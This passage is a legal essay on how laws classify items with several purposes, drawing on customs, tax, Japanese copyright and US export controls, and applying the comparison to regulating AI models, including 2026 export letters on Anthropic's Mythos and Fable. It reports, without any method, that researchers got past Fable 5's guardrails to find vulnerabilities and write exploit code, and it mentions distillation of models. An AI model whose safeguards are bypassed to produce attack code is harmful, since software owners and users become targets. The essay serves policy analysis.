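When something has several important purposes and none clearly ranks first, one solution is to count more than one as primary. The dispute in *Agnew v. Board of Governors* (1946), a banking case, was whether a securities firm was "primarily" engaged in underwriting (selling new securities on behalf of the companies that issued them). Those who favoured a broad reading pointed out that red is a primary colour but not the only one. A dissenting judge likewise thought the firm was primarily engaged in both of its main businesses, underwriting and brokerage.

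The Supreme Court adopted the broad reading when it reviewed the case in 1947. In *Malat*, it treated that decision as an exception suited to the banking statute's purpose. An older edition of the *Commerce Control List* gave the encryption rules similar flexibility by referring to a product's "primary function or set of functions". But if several purposes can rank first, a judge still has to decide what to do when one is forbidden and another is not, which is the problem ranking was supposed to solve.

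Customs law has a more complete rule for machines with several purposes. Almost every country classifies imports under the Harmonized System, a catalogue of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains, and sets import duties by the catalogue's numbered headings. Under the notes to Chapter 84, which covers machinery, customs officers must treat a machine with several purposes "as if its principal purpose were its sole purpose". If no purpose is the principal one, or no heading describes the principal purpose, the machine normally goes under heading 84.79, a catch-all category for machines.

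Judge Lourie (2008), in *Fuji America Corp. v. United States*, applied the rule to machines that place chips and other components on blank circuit boards. Fuji wanted the heading for lifting and handling machinery. No one disputed that the machines lifted and handled boards, but they also had to pick, align and place the components. The court upheld a finding that their principal purpose was to help make finished circuit assemblies. Since no heading described that purpose, the machines fell into the residual category, even though Fuji's heading was more specific and described a step in their work.

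The Harmonized System gives computers their own heading and defines them by what they can do, regardless of what their owners want to calculate. A computer must be able to store programs, let the user program it freely, perform calculations the user specifies, and carry out a program that makes logical decisions without human help. Without their own heading, computers could easily have ended up in the residual category as well, since their owners use them for accounts, games and weather forecasts.

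Officers again classify by purpose when a machine contains a computer but has a specific function other than data processing. They classify the machine by its function, so a sewing machine with a built-in computer counts as a sewing machine.

This is the closest older answer to the problem of general-purpose AI, because it covers each form that versatility can take:

| Kind of machine | How officers classify it | Nearest AI equivalent |
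|---|---|---|
| Several purposes, one of them principal | By the principal purpose | A tutoring service that can also make small talk |
| Several purposes, none principal | In the residual heading | A chatbot with many equally important uses |
| A freely programmable computer | In its own heading, by capability | A foundation model |
| A machine with a computer built in | By the machine's specific function | A résumé screener built on a foundation model |

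Customs officers don't have to classify a computer by a single use, such as accounting, and an importer can't have a sewing machine classified as a computer just because it contains a chip. The AI Act draws a similar distinction between models and systems, and defines a model by the range of tasks it can perform.

But such a rule is easier to apply in a tariff. Every heading has a rate of duty, including the residual one, so Fuji's machines had a known rate as soon as the court classified them. A legislature that creates a residual category for AI still has to decide what companies in it must do, and it can't base those obligations on a primary purpose, because the category is for systems that don't have one. Mistakes may also do more harm in AI regulation, since a misclassified model might reach the public without safeguards it needs, while a misclassified import may only cost the importer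 money.

### Rare uses and the maker's own evidence

Primary-purpose tests work badly when the use that worries people is rare. Suppose a provider handles ten billion conversations a month, and one in ten million is an attempt to get help with a chemical weapon. That makes a thousand dangerous conversations a month, but they are only 0.00001% of use, so they would never rank first by frequency. Ranking by motive or design would not change the result, because the provider neither wants those conversations nor built the model for them.

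If officials gave dangerous uses extra weight in the ranking, they would have to estimate how likely and how serious the harm was, which would turn the test into a risk assessment. It is probably better to keep the primary-purpose test as it is and add separate rules. Export law does this with end-use controls, which can stop a shipment because of how the recipient plans to use the goods.

Alternative conditions like those in section 1201 also help, but only with some products. A design condition would cover a company that fine-tuned a model to design nerve agents, even if it had only three customers. A marketing condition would cover a company that advertised a general model for that purpose. Neither would cover a general chatbot built and sold for ordinary work, even if it occasionally gave dangerous help.

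The maker also produces much of the evidence, because it writes the instructions, chooses the product's name and approves the advertisements. A company could sell the same weights as a "research assistant" in one country and a "companion" in another. Section 1201 limits this problem because a court can consider the design and the market as well as the advertisements. *Generes* suggests another safeguard. The justices were willing to disbelieve a man's account of his own motive when his finances suggested a different one, and a court could likewise compare a provider's stated purpose with its revenue.

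The export rules' documentary duty is useful because the papers must date from the product's development, usually before any dispute, and officials consider them as a whole. A careful company can still write its file with regulators in mind. The general-purpose release depends on not knowing about a particular use, which gives companies some reason to ask customers few questions. The advantage of doing so is limited because a developer that knows its part will go into both controlled and uncontrolled products can also get a release, and because "knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability.

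AI developers could keep better evidence of purpose than marketing plans. Records of the data they selected, the tasks they rewarded during training and the abilities they tested would show much of what they were trying to build. If a company had trained a supposedly general model heavily on methods for making toxins, those records would be hard to reconcile with its marketing. The export rules also give companies a reason to keep such files, because a company with no records can't claim the general-purpose release.

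## Tests that one forbidden purpose fails

Under a primary-purpose test, a forbidden purpose isn't disqualifying as long as a legitimate one outranks it. Under an any-purpose taint rule, the decision-maker looks for a purpose that the law forbids and asks whether it is large enough to count. If it is, the item or transaction fails regardless of its other purposes, so the decision-maker doesn't need to rank them.

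A trace of the forbidden purpose is rarely enough. Lawmakers usually set a threshold, and the few words they choose for it often decide the case:

| Benefit | Purpose that endangers it | How large that purpose must be | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax exemption for charities | Anything outside the charity's exempt purposes | Substantial | The whole exemption |
| Relief under a tax treaty | Obtaining the relief itself | One of the principal purposes | The relief |
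| UK tax deduction for loan interest | Securing a tax advantage | The main purpose, or one of them | The part of the interest attributable to it |
| Japan's copyright exception for uses such as data analysis | Enjoying the work | Any coexisting purpose, on the official reading | The exception |

### A charity with a commercial side

The Better Business Bureau of Washington, D.C., founded in 1920, warned the public about swindlers, taught consumers to buy carefully and tried to convince merchants that misleading advertising was bad business. It had no shareholders and gave its information away. The bureau asked for a refund of the social security taxes it had paid for 1937 to 1941, arguing that it operated exclusively for educational purposes.

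In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court denied the bureau a refund of its social security taxes. Justice Murphy's opinion held that "a single non-educational purpose, if substantial in nature" would destroy the exemption for educational organizations, regardless of the number or importance of their educational purposes. He found such a purpose in the bureau's pursuit of a profitable business community, which he inferred from its name, its activities and a charter that promised to help merchants make money. He therefore didn't have to decide how much of the bureau's work was really education. The bureau was already exempt from income tax as a business league, but Congress had not exempted business leagues from social security taxes.

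In 1959 the Treasury relaxed the requirement that charities operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes to qualify for income tax exemption. Under its regulations, a charity can meet the requirement by engaging "primarily" in activities that accomplish those purposes, but not if more than an insubstantial part of its activities serves other ends. A museum that devotes 70% of its work to exhibitions and 30% to an unrelated hotel would satisfy the "primarily" part but would probably still lose its exemption.

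The regulation gives no percentage for "insubstantial", and it isn't obvious what to measure. In a later case, *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States*, the court refused an exemption because the institute's business purpose was substantial. The size of an organisation's profits could be a factor but was not necessarily decisive. A non-profit laboratory that publishes safety research and sells access to its model would face the same uncertainty, since the sales might bring in most of its money but take up little of its staff's time.

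### Tax treaties and the principal purpose test

Many tax treaties now contain a taint rule called the principal purpose test. It comes from Article 7 of the Multilateral Instrument, a convention drawn up through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that modifies many two-country treaties at once. A transaction can have several principal purposes, and the forbidden one need not be the most important, so this is not a primary-purpose test despite its name.

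The OECD's commentary on its model treaty gives the example of a company that owns shares in a foreign firm. The firm's country taxes dividends paid to the company at 25%, since the two countries have no treaty. It does have a treaty with a third country, under which such dividends are free of tax. The company assigns its right to the next dividends to a bank in that third country. An official would apply the test in four steps:

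1. Identify the treaty benefit, which is a tax rate of zero instead of 25%.
2. Identify the arrangement that led to the benefit, directly or indirectly. Here it is the assignment to the bank.
3. Ask whether it is reasonable to conclude, from all the relevant facts and circumstances, that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement.
4. If so, refuse the benefit, unless the taxpayer can establish that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

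Under the third step, officials don't have to prove what anyone actually thought, because a reasonable inference is enough. Nor can the company keep the benefit by showing that it had an equally important commercial reason for the assignment.

The exception in the fourth step keeps the test from applying to ordinary investment. In another of the OECD's examples, a manufacturer considers three similar countries for a new factory and picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. The treaty may have decided the choice, but the manufacturer keeps the benefit because governments sign tax treaties partly to encourage investment across borders.

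### BlackRock's two main purposes

The UK has a similar rule for company borrowing. Under sections 441 and 442 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009, a company can't deduct the part of its loan interest attributable to an "unallowable purpose", meaning one not among its business or other commercial purposes. Securing a tax advantage is unallowable only if it is one of the company's main purposes in taking part in the loan.

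The Court of Appeal applied these sections in *BlackRock HoldCo 5 LLC v HMRC* (2024). BlackRock, an American asset manager, bought Barclays Global Investors in 2009 for about $13.5 billion. It acquired the American part of the business through a chain of three Delaware companies. The middle one, LLC5, was managed from London, so it was subject to UK tax. LLC5 borrowed $4 billion from the company above it and invested in the company below, which bought the business. Because the dividends LLC5 received were exempt from tax, it had no taxable income to set the interest against. It passed the deductions, free of charge, to other BlackRock companies in the UK.

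Before LLC5's board approved the loans, BlackRock's tax adviser had told it to disregard any UK tax advantage when judging whether the deal was viable for LLC5. A board member testified that he had believed he was following this advice. The tribunal that first heard the case accepted his evidence but still found a tax purpose. It reasoned from *Mallalieu v Drummond* that the tax saving was an inevitable consequence of the loans, just as warmth was an inevitable consequence of the barrister's clothes.

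Lady Justice Falk, who gave the main judgment on appeal, rejected that reasoning and wrote that "something more is needed" than an inevitable tax saving to show a tax purpose. Parliament allows companies to deduct interest, so a tax saving is a normal result of borrowing, and directors might be wrong to ignore it. If an inevitable saving were always a purpose, the rule would put at risk the deduction on every loan that saved enough tax.

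Falk found a tax purpose in the way BlackRock had planned the purchase. Its advisers had suggested a UK company to use the country's "generous tax regime for interest deductions". LLC5 did not control the American business, and its only function was to take out the loans and obtain the tax advantage. The board could honestly have ignored tax when deciding whether the deal was good for LLC5, but that did not settle why LLC5 had borrowed the money. Falk also accepted that LLC5 had a commercial purpose, because it expected its dividends to exceed its interest payments comfortably. It therefore had two main purposes.

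The first tribunal had also found two main purposes, but it attributed all the interest to the commercial one and allowed the whole deduction. The Court of Appeal attributed all the interest to the tax purpose. Falk saw no principled way to assign any particular share of the interest to LLC5's profit, which was more a by-product of the tax planning. *Transfer pricing and unallowable purpose* (Rhind, 2024) put the lost deductions at £654 million.

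Both sides accepted that the court could use a but-for test at this stage, but they reached opposite answers. BlackRock argued that the board would have gone ahead even if the tax relief had disappeared at the last moment, when it was too late to change the plan. Falk asked whether LLC5 would have decided to borrow at all without a tax advantage, and concluded that it would not. She accepted that a division based on economic advantage might be appropriate in another case. Even so, a company that mixes the two purposes can't count on losing only part of its deduction.

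The court decided two more cases on the rule that year. Elliott and Glover (2024) write in *Unallowable purpose and corporate groups* that the court confirmed in the last of them that judges must identify the subjective purpose of the company that is party to the loan. According to Tax Journal's *Five key cases of 2024* (2024), the three judgments together affirmed that the rule applies widely.

### Enjoyment in Japanese copyright law

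Japanese law gives AI developers much more freedom to copy than the UK's exception for non-commercial research does. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) explains that companies can use the exception for profit and that copyright owners can't opt out. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, such as copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

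Enjoyment here means satisfying a person's intellectual or emotional wants by viewing the work, according to AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, a guide from an international association of intellectual property specialists. Someone reading a novel enjoys it in this sense, unlike a program that counts how often one word follows another.

Generative AI blurs the distinction, because a model that has analysed a novel may later print parts of it for a reader. A subcommittee of the Cultural Council, under Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, addressed this problem in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* (March 2024). In its view, a developer who copies works for data analysis cannot rely on Article 30-4 if enjoyment is also a purpose of the copying, even if it is not the main one. AIPPI reports that the agency and most scholars and practitioners consider an element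 of enjoyment enough to rule out the exception.

The document and later official examples, which the Japanese university association AXIES summarises, give developers some idea of where the line falls:

| What the developer does | Does Article 30-4 apply, on the official reading? |
|---|---|
| Copies many works to train a general model, with no aim of reproducing them | Yes, unless the use unreasonably prejudices the owners |
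| Fine-tunes a model so that it will output original expression from the training works | No |
| Fine-tunes a model on a small amount of data, without that aim | Sometimes not |
| Copies works into a store that a chatbot searches, in order to generate similar works | No |
| Trains a model on one artist's works to imitate only the style | Usually yes, though some subcommittee members disagreed |

Developers seldom say that they want a model to reproduce someone's novel, so a court may have to infer the purpose from the model's output. According to Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, overlap between a model's output and its training works does not ordinarily prove a purpose of enjoyment, but it may be one factor if it occurs "remarkably frequently". The December 2023 draft did not include the word "remarkably". The subcommittee added it after Ueno objected that companies might feel they had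 to prevent merely frequent overlap to keep the exception.

Some Japanese lawyers reject the idea of a coexisting purpose. Matsushita (2025), in *On Applying Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning*, argues that no human perceives the works during training, so training involves no enjoyment, even if the developer wants the model to output protected expression. On this view, copyright owners would not suffer, because they could still sue over the output.

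The text of Article 30-4 gives this argument some support, since it lists data analysis as a non-enjoyment use without further conditions. But the article also excludes copying done to let another person enjoy a work, and a company that trains a model to reprint novels clearly intends people to read them. Ueno also points to Article 47-5, which separately permits minor displays of a work that are incidental to a search or data analysis, along with the preparation for them. Parliament would have had less need for that article if Article 30-4 already permitted copying aimed at such displays.

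Under Article 47-5, a chatbot that searches newspaper articles and summarises them may still be lawful even if it falls outside Article 30-4, provided it shows only minor, incidental extracts.

Publishers have since sued over this kind of service in the Tokyo District Court. In August 2025 Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, for an injunction and ¥2.2 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). The Yomiuri Shimbun group sued separately for about ¥2.1 billion. Perplexity disputes the claims, according to OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). The 2024 document has no binding force, so the judges don't have to follow it. Its drafters intend to review it as rulings accumulate.

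Japan's government has been working on a voluntary code for generative AI. In the draft, it urges developers to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. A government study group on intellectual property in the AI era discussed revisions to the draft in August 2026. A voluntary code can't change Article 30-4, but better disclosure would help copyright owners show what a developer was trying to build.

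### One planned deal or millions of users

BlackRock's case shows why tax authorities like taint rules. LLC5 held preference shares that carried annual dividends of up to $720 million before any extra payments, and the judges accepted that profit was a real purpose. If they had ranked the purposes by the sums of money involved, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Generes*, the commercial purpose might have come first. Well-advised companies can often add a profitable activity to a tax scheme, but this doesn't help them under a taint rule, because officials never weigh that activity against the tax purpose.

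The same feature is dangerous when the threshold is low. Nearly every business loan saves tax, and nearly every capable language model can help someone break a rule. Falk's distinction between a purpose and an inevitable effect offers some protection. A company that releases a general chatbot may know that some customers will ask for long passages from novels, but on her reasoning that knowledge does not by itself make reproducing novels one of the company's purposes. A court would need further evidence, such as training records showing that the company rewarded exact reproduction.

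That protection disappears if the rule depends on the users' purposes, since for almost any purpose a legislature might forbid, at least one user among millions will have it. Raising the threshold to "substantial" would spare most products but bring back the problem of rare but serious uses, because a regulator would have to decide whether to measure them by their share of all use or by their number. The judges in *Better Business Bureau* didn't face that choice, because the commercial purpose was present throughout the organisation.

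Taint rules therefore suit a single planned transaction better than a mass-market product. In BlackRock's case, the court could examine one company, one board meeting and the advisers' plan. The group that lost the deductions had designed the scheme and could have avoided the loss by leaving LLC5 out. A chatbot's users don't decide its purposes together. If the provider loses its permission to operate because of a few fraudsters, lawful users lose the service too, while the fraudsters can move to another one.

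Regulators can still use a taint rule for AI if they apply it to a provider's separate decisions, such as a choice of training data or a contract with one customer. Export officials similarly stop a particular shipment because of one feared end use. A legislature that wanted a low threshold could add an exception like the one for treaties, so that a court could excuse a developer whose model quotes a few lines of a poem to help students analyse it.

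Under the Japanese reading, each decision is already assessed separately, because Article 30-4 applies to each use of a work. Suppose a company trains a general model on a million books and, a year later, fine-tunes a copy to reproduce one artist's manga. The exception doesn't cover copying the manga for fine-tuning, but the earlier training remains lawful unless the company planned the reproduction from the start. If a user instead prompts the general model to produce a page of manga, the exception normally still covers the company's original copying, and the artist has to sue over the output.

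## Export controls on end use: how one feared use can restrict the whole item

Export officials can stop a shipment of pumps to a weapons plant and still let a dairy buy the same pumps, because they judge each transaction separately.

### Lists and catch-alls

Export law has two layers. The first is a set of government lists of sensitive goods, software and technology. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations, whatever the buyer wants it for. Most entries describe technical features, but some depend on whether a developer "specially designed" the item for a controlled function.

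The US list covers AI chips above a certain total processing performance, or TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* explains that TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The limit for sales to China is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send an H100 to a Chinese hospital, even if the hospital would use it only to read X-rays.

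The second layer consists of end-use controls, which apply because of what the recipient will do with an item, even if the item is on no list. In the EU, the main one is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the national authority has told it that the items "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part", for one of these uses:

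- making, handling or spreading chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or making missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from an EU country without permission.

The words "in part" make Article 4 an any-purpose taint rule. If a factory would use a pump to make fertiliser six days a week and weapons on the seventh, the authority can require a licence for the pump. The article leaves open whose intention counts, though in practice it will nearly always be the recipient's.

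The threshold is higher when the authorities have not contacted the exporter. The exporter must then notify the authority only if it is aware that the items *are* intended for a listed use, and the authority decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspecting such a use. The provider of a general chatbot would seldom be aware of a customer's weapons project, so in most cases Article 4 would affect it only after an official notice.

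The American end-use controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for civilian and dual-use items. Part 744 contains many separate prohibitions, each with its own feared use or user. Three of them show the range:

| Section | Feared use | Where the use takes place |
|---|---|---|
| 744.4 | Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere |
| 744.22 | Military intelligence | A set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela |
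| 744.24, added in November 2026 | Large amounts of computing power for companies based in China and certain other places | Data centres anywhere |

An exporter generally needs a licence under these sections if it has "knowledge" of the feared use when it ships. Officials may infer knowledge if the exporter consciously disregards facts it knows or wilfully avoids learning more. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask why a bakery wants a centrifuge would therefore struggle to claim ignorance.

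The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement directly, by notifying an exporter that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk of the feared use. Once a company receives this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, it needs a licence whatever it believes about its customers. The letters go to individual companies and are usually confidential. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the bureau sent Nvidia such letters as recently as 2025 about sales of certain products to China.

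### Controlled parts inside other products

A small part can restrict a whole product, much as one feared use can. The strictest version of this restriction is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items. A part on the US Munitions List stays under those rules even after someone builds it into a civilian product. Lawyers call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the part. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exports of airliners whose instruments contained the QRS-11, a small gyroscope chip that missile makers also used.

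The Export Administration Regulations are less strict about foreign products with American parts. Under their *de minimis* rule, a foreign manufacturer calculates what percentage of its product's value comes from controlled US content, meaning content that would need a licence if sent to the same destination on its own. The product generally falls outside the US rules if that share is 25% or less, or 10% or less for a few heavily sanctioned destinations, such as Iran and Cuba.

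Suppose a German machine tool sells for $100,000 and contains US parts worth $20,000, all controlled for the destination in question. Because the US parts make up 20% of the price, the manufacturer could send the tool to a country with the 25% limit without US permission, but not to Iran. If one of the parts were a $50 item from the Munitions List, the manufacturer would need permission for both destinations.

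The *de minimis* rule is a taint rule with a numerical threshold, and it works well for parts with prices. It would be harder to apply to a Korean translation service built on American model weights, assuming the weights were controlled. The company might pay little for the weights even if they performed nearly all of the translation, so the result would depend heavily on how its accountants valued them.

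### The letters about Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government applied an end-use control to general-purpose AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models, or giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

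HSF Kramer describe Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with guardrails added for public use. Within days of its release, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails, which let them use the model to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

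The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, who needed no licence.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter releasing Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure in the United States. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

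On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal, but HSF Kramer rely on Anthropic's announcement that day. In the meantime Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, which a provider has reason to do when an export rule depends on who the user is.

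### Whether access to a model is an export

The June letter treated a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export of the model behind it. When a student in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's country.

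The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving an ordinary user access to Fable is not such a release. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access doesn't "reveal" the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. However, letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work directly with the weights probably would be a release.

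The bureau had also told companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website. They add that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

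The government would probably reply that giving access to a model amounts to giving the model away if enough of its answers can reproduce much of it. In a method called distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a strong argument against a rule covering every user, since hardly anyone with a Fable account is distilling the model, but it is a weaker argument when a customer sends millions of carefully chosen questions. The government could have written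 a narrower order for such customers.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter didn't identify one. The regulations' definition includes "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they contain the information needed to develop a controlled item. This would work better for a foundation model than a rule about the whole model, because an answer has far fewer uses. For example, a detailed design for a controlled missile part could count as technology, but a recipe would not. But the June letter covered the models themselves, regardless of what anyone asked them to produce.

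Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. That would have been hard to reconcile with its best argument, that its users never receive the software.

### Whether a rule about some countries can cover everyone

The letter cited section 744.22(b), under which the bureau can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in the countries of concern. The government can use that risk to argue for restricting sales to other countries too. A buyer in Dubai, for example, can pass goods on to Russia, so a rule about Russian intelligence can justify stopping a sale in Dubai. A chatbot account is even easier to pass on, because an intelligence officer needs only the password to use it.

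Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for its fear, but calls the requirement, which applied regardless of country or end use, "without precedent". The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The diversion argument also has no obvious limit. A foreign agent could borrow an American's password as easily as a Canadian's, yet Americans needed no licence. If the possibility of diversion were enough, the bureau could use section 744.22 to require a worldwide licence for almost any capable software, and the section's list of countries would have little effect.

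The government's other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it has no list of countries. One form of interim control it lists is informing a particular person that a licence is required. This makes it a better basis for a worldwide order than section 744.22. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and a challenger could ask when that happened for Mythos and Fable.

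According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, did the assessment work. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval, and this one did not go through that review.

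Kessler's case for acting quickly has some force, because if a bypass lets any customer write working attack code, attackers can keep using it during a month of consultation. But acting that quickly left no one outside the department able to check whether the danger justified a worldwide order. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that this process was not. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

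Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". He was discussing a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. An executive order had created the scheme ten days before the letter. Companies will presumably consider what happened to Fable when deciding whether to take part.

Anthropic did not go to court, but Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected in sanctions law. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they can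 continue if the government withdrew it voluntarily and could easily reimpose it. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements, which would help Legion argue that the controls could return.

### Chips that serve customers at a distance

The bureau's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, avoids much of this argument. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres. Under the bureau's older opinions, renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules. The new rule controls the chips, which someone has to ship, and treats remote access as their end use, so officials don't have to decide whether renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the older position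 without entirely overturning it.

The new control is section 744.24. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

1. It is sending advanced AI chips, or related equipment, software or technology that the section covers.
2. It has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that a data centre will use them.
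3. It also has knowledge that the data centre provides "significant" computing power, more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

The data centre's own location doesn't matter. A site in Norway that rents enough chips to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company meets the third condition. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

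The rule also covers changes of use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the site starts serving such customers in significant volumes after the chips arrive. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This part is open to challenge because the chips may not move when the customers change. Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

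Commercial recommender systems, such as the software a shop uses to suggest products, are exempt because the bureau considers them a smaller threat. This brings back a little of the mixed-use problem, since the same chips could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model overnight. The operator therefore has to know what its customer runs on them.

The *de minimis* rule doesn't apply here either. A manufacturer in Taiwan can't avoid the control by building American chips into a server whose other parts are worth far more. Morrison Foerster calls this a see-through provision, and in that respect the control resembles the arms regulations.

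### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the newer B200 at 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives a TPP of 36,000. The GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems run at 2,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000.

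| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips a site can provide to these customers without crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 16,000 | 750 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200, per GPU | 40,000 | 300 |

A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, so the limit is a little over four racks. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates an earlier rule's quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 chips, close to the figure for the H100.

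The threshold is low by the bureau's earlier standards. In January 2025 the bureau was willing to let exporters send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,680 H100s, because it considered that amount to pose no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The two figures measure different things, since the earlier one limited shipments to eligible buyers and the new one limits the computing power available to customers the bureau distrusts.

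### How a quantity limit makes a taint rule workable

Suppose a data centre in Norway plans to install 20,000 H100s. Without a threshold, the whole order would need a licence if one Chinese start-up rented eight of the chips to test a translation app. With the threshold, the operator can serve that start-up and many others like it. Counting rented chips is also much easier than deciding whether a purpose is "substantial", the word Justice Murphy used for charities without giving a number.

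Above the threshold, suppliers again need a licence for all the covered chips they knowingly send to the site. If a Chinese company rents 800 of the 20,000 chips, it uses only 4% of the site, but the licence requirement also applies to the chips for Norwegian hospitals. An operator can avoid this by turning the customer away or limiting it to 750 chips.

Companies may also try to stay just below a fixed number. An operator might split the 800 chips evenly between two buildings. The bureau anticipated this, so it added up the chips across "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer might still rent from several unconnected operators, but training one large model across all their chips would be harder.

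Quantity is a reasonable measure of danger here because the bureau is mainly worried about advanced models, which take a great deal of computing power to train or run at scale. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. A company limited to 750 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A quantity limit would be much less useful against a request for help with a chemical weapon, because a single good answer might be enough. A limit on the number of questions would not have addressed the fear behind the June letter either, since one working attack program can do serious damage. For harms like these, a regulator has to look at what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

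### The control on model weights

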